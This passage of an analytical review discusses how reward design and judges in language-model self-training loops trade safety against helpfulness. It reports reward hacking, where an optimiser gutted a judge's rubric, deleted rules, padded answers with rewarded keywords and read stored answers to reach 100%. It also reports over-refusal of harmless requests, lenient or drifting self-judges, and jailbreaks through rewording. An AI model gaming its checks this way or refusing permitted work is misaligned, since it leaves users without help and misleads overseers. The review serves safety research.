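These figures show that a model can supply a useful safety signal, but not that the signal still works when helpfulness is rewarded too, because Lee and colleagues trained for harmlessness and helpfulness as separate tasks. The evaluators marked each answer only as harmless or harmful, so a model that declined everything would have done very well. The researchers also had a model score answers directly during training, in one case using a judge identical to the starting model. They did this for summaries and helpfulness,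 but not for harmlessness.

### Giving credit for partial help

Rewarding refusals as such causes a problem even when the weights are right. The model learns to either answer or decline each request, and its choice can depend on how the request is worded. OpenAI's o3 refused to give details of a firing circuit for a pyrotechnic charge when the request sounded malicious, but gave them in full when the same request read like an engineering problem.

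*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward used for GPT-5 that instead multiplies helpfulness by safety. An answer gets 1 for safety if it follows OpenAI's policy, 0 for a serious violation and something in between for a borderline one. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safe alternative. An explained refusal therefore scores above 0, which removes the tie between blunt refusals and dangerous answers.

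The researchers trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in the method of safety training. The first learned when to refuse, and the second learned from the product. Both models then answered 2,000 real ChatGPT requests about illicit behaviour, and reviewers compared the answers. They judged 90% of the second model's answers safe and 87% of the first's, which the researchers treat as a match. The second model gave the more helpful answer in 53% of comparisons and the first in 30%.

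GPT-5 and o3 showed a similar pattern, with 90% and 85% of answers judged safe, but they differ in many other ways. Both of the smaller models had a safety criterion, so the controlled comparison shows which kind of criterion works better but doesn't show what happens without one.

The failures were also milder. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with the product than with refusal training. On requests about dangerous biology, an automated grader put 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers in the two most harmful of four classes, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The one setback was on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where the smaller model trained on the product scored slightly lower for safety than its refusal-trained counterpart on the automated measure.

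Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where the automated score increased by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1, the same as an irrelevant answer, while general safety advice scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3. A model could therefore gain a point or more by adding advice or suggesting an alternative, without disclosing anything it previously withheld.

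A model trained on this reward should refuse less often and still be as safe, since the reward is not meant to preserve refusals. An evaluator who counted only refusals would mistake the drop for a loss of safety.

### Capping the reward

A third option is to let the safety score set a ceiling. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, use

reward = min( harmlessness, average of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness )

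If we leave out honesty, the invented example gives 0 for compliance, 0.6 for the refusal and 0.75 for the safe completion. A refusal with no helpfulness would still score 0.5, so the cap, unlike the product, protects blunt refusals.

The scores come from 167 questions about each answer, grouped into 40 dimensions. Some are yes-or-no questions, and failing one gives the whole dimension the minimum score of −1. Dineen and colleagues say this ensures that harmful answers get negative rewards. But the harmlessness score averages several dimensions, so an answer that gives a recipe for poison might still score well if it is polite and otherwise unobjectionable. If ten dimensions applied, and an answer failed one and got full marks on the other nine, its harmlessness score would be 0.8.

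They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had tuned to comply with harmful requests. The model first learned to write a draft, reflect on it and revise it. Then it went through 100 steps of GRPO on 1,600 harmful requests, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. Across six test sets, the average attack success rate fell from about 73% to 26%. Two ordinary reward models, used in the same way, reduced it only to 42% and 43%.

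The advantage was much smaller on HarmBench's seven kinds of attack, at 51% compared with about 55%. Two of the seven results exactly match a rival model's, including the margins of error, so there may be a copying mistake.

The model refused only 0.67% of harmless requests, but probably not because of the cap. A model trained with the same reward but without the drafting and reflection refused 23% of them. The two rival models, which kept the reflection step, refused about as rarely as the main one.

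### Safety items in detailed rubrics

Many rubrics list separate criteria for each request. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, which covers medicine and science, a language model writes 7 to 20 items per question and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a common or serious error to avoid. When the researchers add up the items, the four labels have weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

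One of the published examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe course is to start with about 150. The rubric's only pitfall item covers the risks of correcting the acidity too fast and carries 17% of the total weight. Two other items also reward caution, one for recommending the smaller dose and one for explaining why. Together the three carry 49%. A careful answer could score 100%, while one that recommended the full dose without a warning could score at most 51%.

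Specific items like these can reward caution strongly, because the careful answer is also the correct one, but only if whoever writes the rubric thinks of the danger. When the researchers retrained the model without any of the pitfall items, it scored 37.2% overall on HealthBench, the same as with them. The researchers suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which serious mistakes another model will make. The overall score covers much more than safety, so it could also have hidden a change in how often the model gave dangerous advice.

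The weight on safety can vary with the request too. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to set the weights on helpfulness and safety for requests that combine images and text. A request where only helpfulness matters might get 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while a neutral one gets 0.5 for each. With equal weights, the refusal in the invented example scores higher than compliance. But if GPT-4o misclassified a dangerous request as harmless and set its safety weight to 0, the reward for that request would again depend only on helpfulness.

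They also trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one on helpfulness labels, one on harmlessness labels and one on both. The table shows how often each version's answers beat the original model's on one test set, where 50% means no change.

| Labels | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Harmlessness only | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Both | 45.8% | 56.1% |

Helpfulness labels alone made the answers more harmful, as we would expect from the single-aim reward models. More surprisingly, harmlessness labels alone made the answers less helpful but not more harmless on this test. The answers became more harmless only with both kinds of labels.

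### When the criterion causes over-refusal

A safety criterion can also favor refusals of harmless requests if the judge mistakes a good answer for a dangerous one. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process, and the answer and the refusal again score 0.8 and 0.2 for helpfulness. With half the weight on safety, the refusal scores higher overall if the judge's safety score for the answer drops below 0.4. Under the product, the safety score would have to drop below 0.25. Giving safety enough weight in a sum to keep refusals of dangerous requests in place also makes the sum more sensitive to this kind of mistake.

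Gaps in the data can have the same effect. The human-data results in the table above come from a revised model. Mu and colleagues' first version refused every harmless request in the test set and had a perfect safety score. Only a third of the human comparisons for harmless requests included a refusal ranked as a bad answer, and good refusals outnumbered bad ones by three to one in the safety data. As a result, the reward model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as real answers. The researchers fixed the worst of the problem by swapping in refusals as examples of bad answers.

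A direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the kind of request. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each training request as harmful or harmless. A refusal earns points if the request is harmful and loses points if it is harmless. Good answers to harmless requests earn extra points for helpfulness. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this cut the attack success rate on WildGuardTest from 27% to 0.3%. It also lowered the share of harmless questions that the model answered from 96.3% to 93.1%, while training on plain refusals lowered it to 87.3%. On two smaller models, AlphaAlign raised the share slightly.

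The drawback is a cruder measure of safety. A program recognises refusals by stock phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply", so a safe completion scores no higher than full compliance when the request is harmful.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also use different rewards for the two kinds of request, but they score whether the final answer is safe rather than whether the model refuses. In the invented example, the refusal and the safe completion would both score 1. More unusually, they give the model a small reward for harmful reasoning before it answers. They argue that models over-refuse because they avoid thinking through what an ambiguous request could mean, and that a model that explores the dangerous reading can more easily tell whether it applies.

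Their first attempt applied the combined reward to the whole output, and the reasoning grew more and more harmful. Although the reward was meant for harmful requests, the effect spread to ordinary tasks, and answers to harmless requests became less helpful. Training became stable once they rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. The final 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced safety and over-refusal better than the other open models of its size that they tested.

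### Requests that put the criterion to use

Even a perfect safety criterion has little effect if the training requests are all harmless. Nearly every answer to a question about algebra or car cleaning is safe, so nearly every answer scores 1 for safety. A weighted sum then adds the same amount to each of those answers' scores, and a product multiplies each score by 1, so both rank those answers as a helpfulness-only rubric would.

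This matters for loops such as Absolute-Zero, whose models lost refusals while training on harmless coding problems. A safety score would have been almost the same for every solution, so it could not have counteracted the loss of refusals on requests for malicious code. The loop would have needed to include some of those requests, so that compliant answers could lose points.

The successful experiments all included such requests, often in large numbers. In *Constitutional AI*, they made up just over half of the roughly 1.3 million requests used for reinforcement learning. A fixed set of requests can also become less useful as the model improves, because once all its answers to a request are safe, the safety score can no longer separate them. By the second round of Dai and colleagues' work, the model already handled most of the original safety-related requests well. In each later round, the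 researchers therefore attacked the model themselves and added the requests that had succeeded.

Training on harmful requests alone is not enough either, because a model can do well on them by always refusing. Kim and Kumar mixed in harmless requests to prevent this. The most useful harmless requests are those that look dangerous, because a model that refuses too broadly will lose points on them. A small number may be enough, since the faulty comparisons that led Mu and colleagues' model to refuse everything made up only 1% of its reward model's training data.

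## Does safety have to be enforced outside the loop?

A safety criterion is only as reliable as the judge that applies it. In a self-training loop, that judge may be the model being trained, so it can change with each round. Developers can guard against this by keeping part of the safety work outside the loop, which can mean four things.

Developers can use a fixed judge, whose weights don't change during training. They can hold back a set of safety tests and stop training, or discard a round, if the model fails them. They can also give the model separate safety training after the loop, or filter harmful requests and answers after deployment. Only the fixed judge affects what the model learns during the loop. Developers use the tests to reject a bad result, the later training to try to reverse it, and the filters to try to keep it from reaching users.

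### Loops that made models safer

Self-training doesn't have to make models less safe, since several loops have made them safer from round to round. Each relied on something outside the loop's control, which varied considerably from one loop to another.

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) came closest to leaving safety to the model. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct to reason about the risks of a request before answering it. In each of three rounds, the model explored many lines of reasoning for about 10,000 requests, half of them related to safety, and rated its final answers for helpfulness and safety. A fixed formula combined the two ratings so that any answer rated safe scored higher than any answer rated unsafe. The researchers then traced the scores back to individual reasoning steps and used DPO to favour the steps that had led to higher-scoring answers.

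The table shows the results for Llama. The jailbreak score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The last row shows a comparison model that the researchers trained with Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method.

| Version | Jailbreak score (StrongREJECT) | Refusals of toxic requests (WildChat) | Win rate (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 47.9% | 25.6% |
| After warm-up | 0.65 | 50.7% | 31.2% |
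| After round 1 | 0.70 | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| After round 2 | 0.80 | 69.0% | 36.2% |
| After round 3 | 0.88 | 69.9% | 38.7% |
| Self-rewarding method | 0.46 | 49.8% | 26.4% |

Repeating the loop mattered, because the jailbreak score reached only 0.73 when the researchers used all the requests in a single round. But about half of Llama's total gain on that score, and three quarters of Qwen2's, came from a warm-up stage before the loop, which used examples written by GPT-4o to teach the model to reason. The harmful requests and the formula that put safety first also came from outside the loop.

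The models may also have become slightly too cautious. On a test of how they handle private information, Llama's score fell from 0.80 after the first round to 0.74 after the third, and Qwen2's fell from 0.86 to 0.76 in the last round. When a rival method did very badly on this test, Zhang and colleagues attributed the result to the model refusing harmless questions about privacy.

The plain self-rewarding method also increased refusals. Llama's refusals of harmful XSTest requests rose from 88% to 99%, and Qwen2's from 72.5% to 96%. The researchers attribute this to the models' existing tendency to refuse such requests outright, which fits the evidence that safety-trained judges can favour refusals. The tendency did not carry over well to jailbreaks. How far this result applies to helpfulness-only rubrics depends on whether the judge in that comparison had a safety criterion.

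*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests to provoke either dangerous answers or needless refusals, and the defender answers them. The WildGuard classifier, which stays fixed during training, labels whether each request and each answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

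For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the attack success rate on disguised harmful requests fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. The model also answered more of the harmless but alarming requests in XSTest, up from 92.4% to 94.9%. However, it answered somewhat fewer harmless requests disguised as attacks, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 3 points. Training the attacker and defender together also kept the attacks varied, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender ended up using a single tactic in 86% of its attacks.

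Liu and colleagues support this design with a theorem. It assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less, so the defender can guarantee a score of at least zero by refusing everything. At an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, no prompt can push the defender's score below zero, because the attacker would already be using that prompt. The defender's answers would therefore all be safe, but only according to the reward model, so even in theory the standard of safety comes from outside the loop. Real training also stops short of equilibrium. An attack spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded 80% of the time against the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 88% before training.

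The third loop, Self-MOA, rebuilt safety in models whose safety training had been removed. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) first removed that training from four chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They then ran the loop on each model. Versions of the model disguised harmful requests, concentrating on disguises that had worked, and the model learned from pairs of its own answers. Two fixed models scored those answers, Llama Guard 3 for safety and UltraLM for helpfulness, with 99% of the weight on safety.

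On requests meant to provoke harmful answers, safety improved by 41.2% on average while helpfulness fell by 9.4%. On these requests, the models were 17.1% safer than versions trained on about 70,000 human-labelled comparisons, although Self-MOA used 6 to 11 times less data. On harmless requests, helpfulness fell by 4.1%. The experiment shows that a loop with outside judges can restore safety, but leaves open whether it would preserve the safety a model already has. Saha and colleagues warn that results may differ for models that start out safety-trained.

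Of these three loops, only the one in *STAIR* had the model being trained judge safety itself. The paper is good evidence that a model can apply a safety standard to itself for three rounds, after a warm-up and with a formula that never lets helpfulness outweigh safety.

### Judges that change with the model

When the judge and the model share weights, training that makes the model more willing to comply may also make the judge more lenient. The safety criterion would then stay in the rubric but have less effect. In the previous section's invented example, which weights helpfulness and safety equally, a refusal scores 0.60 and a fully compliant, dangerous answer scores 0.40, because the judge gives the dangerous answer 0 for safety. If the judge becomes lenient enough to give that answer 0.5 for safety, it scores 0.65, which is higher than the refusal.

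*Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (Nghiem, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared self-judges with outside judges over five cycles of training. It used four small models and invented medical requests that ranged from harmless to highly dangerous. The judge sorted each answer as compliant, cautious or a refusal. A fixed table then scored the answer for safety, not helpfulness, based on how harmful the request was. The dataset already labeled each request's harmfulness, so even a self-judge never had to decide it.

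To check the self-judges, the researchers had GPT-4o mini classify the same answers. Its verdicts had agreed well with their own on a sample of 200. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, judged itself much as GPT-4o mini did throughout. The other three were less reliable:

- Llama 3.1 8B began as an overly strict judge of its answers to harmless requests, and over-refusal rose sharply in later cycles.
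- Meditron, a medical version of Llama, became much stricter, but its own verdicts understated the change.
- Mistral 7B consistently rated itself safer than GPT-4o mini did.

Models that agreed more with GPT-4o mini before training tended to give more trustworthy verdicts later, so developers may be able to spot a poor self-judge before training it.

Meditron changed the most. After a single cycle, one version's safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless requests that it refused or answered with undue caution rose from 17% to 79%. A self-judged loop can therefore make a model refuse too much or too little, depending on what the loop rewards and on the judge's existing bias.

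Nghiem and colleagues then used Llama 3.2 3B as an outside judge for Meditron and Mistral. This partly corrected both models, but the judge also made errors. Before fine-tuning, it overstated how often the models wrongly refused harmless requests. After the researchers fine-tuned it to imitate GPT-4o mini, it matched 86% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on new answers but understated wrongful refusals by a wider margin than it had overstated them before. Models trained with the fine-tuned judge were safer but refused more harmless requests, so its high accuracy in a one-off test did not make it the better judge over five cycles.

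A model that judges its own outputs can also stop distinguishing safe ones from unsafe ones altogether. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to continue passages of text safely and then label its own continuation "Safe" or "Unsafe". An outside judge scored the continuations and supplied the labels that the model learned to imitate.

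As the continuations became safer, more and more of those verdicts were "Safe". The model learned to output "Safe" almost regardless of what it had written. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, it labelled fewer than 10% as unsafe. The researchers fixed this by training the verdicts only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe continuation, which raised accuracy to about 86%.

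The judge fails because the loop succeeds in making answers safer. If 95% of a model's answers are safe, a judge that always says "Safe" is right 95% of the time, and the unsafe examples it needs to learn from keep getting rarer. The faulty verdicts did no damage in this study because the outside judge set the reward throughout. In a loop that relied on them, every answer would get the same safety score, so the rubric would in effect reward only helpfulness. Tan and colleagues studied a small model that continues text, so their results don't show how quickly this would happen to a chat model that refuses requests.

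### Mechanical checks

A fixed judge can't drift, but it can make the same mistake every time, and training will then favour the answers it overrates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running loops in which one model rewrote another model's prompt to raise that second model's score. Most of the work was checking contracts against legal and company rules, and some was rating code quality. The loops changed prompts rather than weights, and Wahi did not measure refusals, but the paper shows in detail what happens when a loop optimises for a flawed score.

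In one case, the optimising model replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software set every rating to a default of 3 out of 5. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's earlier ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version. In another case, a data error had labelled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The reviewing model lost points for correctly flagging the missing clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from its instructions.

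The optimiser also found errors that nobody had pointed out to it. One judge rewarded certain keywords, so the optimiser instructed the reviewing model to put them into every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but the model became no better at finding faults in contracts. A helpfulness loop could similarly learn to open dangerous answers with a sentence of concern that the judge rewards, without making the answers any safer.

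Rewriting the judge's rubric didn't help much, as the judge's exact agreement with reference ratings of code stayed between 43% and 46% over four revisions. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 43% to 52% with the same criteria. Most of the reference ratings came from another model that the team had tuned to match engineers' scores, so these figures only partly measure agreement with people.

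Wahi concludes that mechanical rules should determine which changes are accepted, with a model judge serving only as an adviser. In the resulting system, a model reviews each proposed change, but it can't approve one that has failed a fixed check. These checks limit the number of edits, look for forbidden instructions and confirm that the output keeps its required format. The system also reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. In roughly 50 iterations, such rules blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

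The system also includes test cases that a model could pass only by cheating. Wahi discovered their value by accident, when models that scored 100% turned out to have read the answers from stored files. One of them, a contract reviewer, scored 68% without access to those files.

The principle is sound, but the checks depend more on model judgement than they appear to. For free-form contract reviews, a model decides whether each answer passes, so the rule against a falling pass rate depends on that model's judgement. A check on refusals would have the same problem. Developers could discard any round after which the model refused fewer than 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests, or more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The thresholds would be mechanical, but something would still have to decide which answers count as refusals. A program that looks for stock phrases, like AlphaAlign's, would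 miss safe completions, and a classifier that recognises them is another model whose errors the loop could exploit.

A practical way to check safety gains is to test the model with judges that played no part in training. Gains that hold up under several unrelated judges are much harder to explain as the model exploiting an error in one of them. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test to see whether their model had merely learned to satisfy WildGuard. When they used two other judges to assess new attacks, the trained models still did better than the originals. When they trained with a classifier from a different developer and tested with WildGuard, most safety scores improved further.

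### Repair after training

Developers can also let the loop run and repair the model afterwards. Shao and colleagues tried this on the general 7-billion-parameter Absolute-Zero model, which had learned to code through self-training. They applied DPO with 1,000 pairs of answers from a public safety dataset, and the share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64% measured before self-training.

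The researchers conclude that the repair was insufficient, but the remaining gap is too small to show this. The repair restored 13 of the 18 safe answers lost in self-training, and a difference of 5 answers in 400 could easily be chance. The model also had no chat training, so it had few learned refusals to restore. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, restored a chat model's refusals with ten examples.

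Shao and colleagues found clearer evidence of incomplete repair in agents that learn from notes. Telling their coding agent to treat its notes as "references" and decide for itself raised its refusal rate for malicious code requests from 54.4% to 66.9%, far short of the 99.4% it had started with. The attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The instruction was still worth adding, because it did not make the agent any worse at fixing software.

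The same kind of instruction lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour in the customer service, sales, medical and finance cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. Deleting the notes would lower the rate further, but the agent would also lose the useful lessons. Developers can't delete one effect of training from a model's weights like this, and would have to go back to an earlier copy.

To repair a model, people also have to know what has gone wrong and supply suitable data. A set of harmful requests paired with good refusals may restore refusals, but it won't teach the model to admit doubt about a legal question or to ask before deleting files. If a loop has weakened several kinds of caution, developers have to find and repair each one.

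### Filters around the model

A filter can stop a dangerous answer even if the model no longer refuses anything. Developers can also update it without retraining the model, which makes it useful against a newly discovered attack. But a filter doesn't change the model, so any harmful request or answer the filter misses gets through.

Filters are also not included with open weights, so anyone who downloads a model can run it without its developer's filter. The Absolute-Zero models are public, so a filter on one company's service would not apply to copies that people run themselves.

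Tan and colleagues offer a partial alternative in which the model acts as its own filter. It wrote eight continuations of each passage, judged them and kept the one it rated safest. This raised the share of safe results from 94.6% to 98.2%, averaged over five tests. When a judge about 86 times larger chose from the eight, the share rose to 99.4%. The model's own filter is part of its weights and is distributed with them, but a user who wants harmful text can ignore its verdicts. The filter also depends on the model remaining a reliable judge, which required training on balanced examples with external labels.

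Safety filters are a poor remedy for lost caution. They can block a recipe for a poison, but they are not designed to detect when a confident answer about medication should have included a warning. An overconfident answer to a harmless question may contain nothing that a filter would flag.

### Tests that can stop a release

Held-out tests don't change the model's weights either, but they can keep a damaged model from being used, provided that failing them has consequences. A rule against any loss of safety, like the check in *Enmo Safety*, prevents trading safety for helpfulness, which Tülu 3's averaged score allowed.

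Choosing the best of several new versions isn't enough either, because they may all be worse than the old one. In the healthcare study, Nghiem and colleagues trained two versions in each cycle and carried the better one forward. Their measure weighted safety at 60% and answering harmless requests at 40%. By that measure, the Meditron version that wrongly held back on 79% of harmless requests scores about 0.57, while the original model scores 0.67.

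Developers should also compare each round's model with the original model, not only with the previous round's. Suppose a loop lowers refusals of harmful requests by one percentage point per round. On a test of 200 requests, that is two fewer refusals per round, which developers could reasonably put down to chance. After ten rounds, though, the model would refuse 20 fewer of the 200 requests.

If developers use the same test to choose between versions in every round, the loop may adapt to it. Wahi therefore hid the test cases from the models that proposed changes and revealed only the overall pass rate. But most of the held-out sets had only four to eight cases, too few to detect anything except a severe failure. The largest had 19 cases, and performance on it rose by 10.5 points. This was close to the 11.1-point rise on the cases used for improvement, which suggests that the gain was real.

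A held-out test can't catch a fault that nobody thought to measure, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even if they were hard to measure and user trials had gone well.
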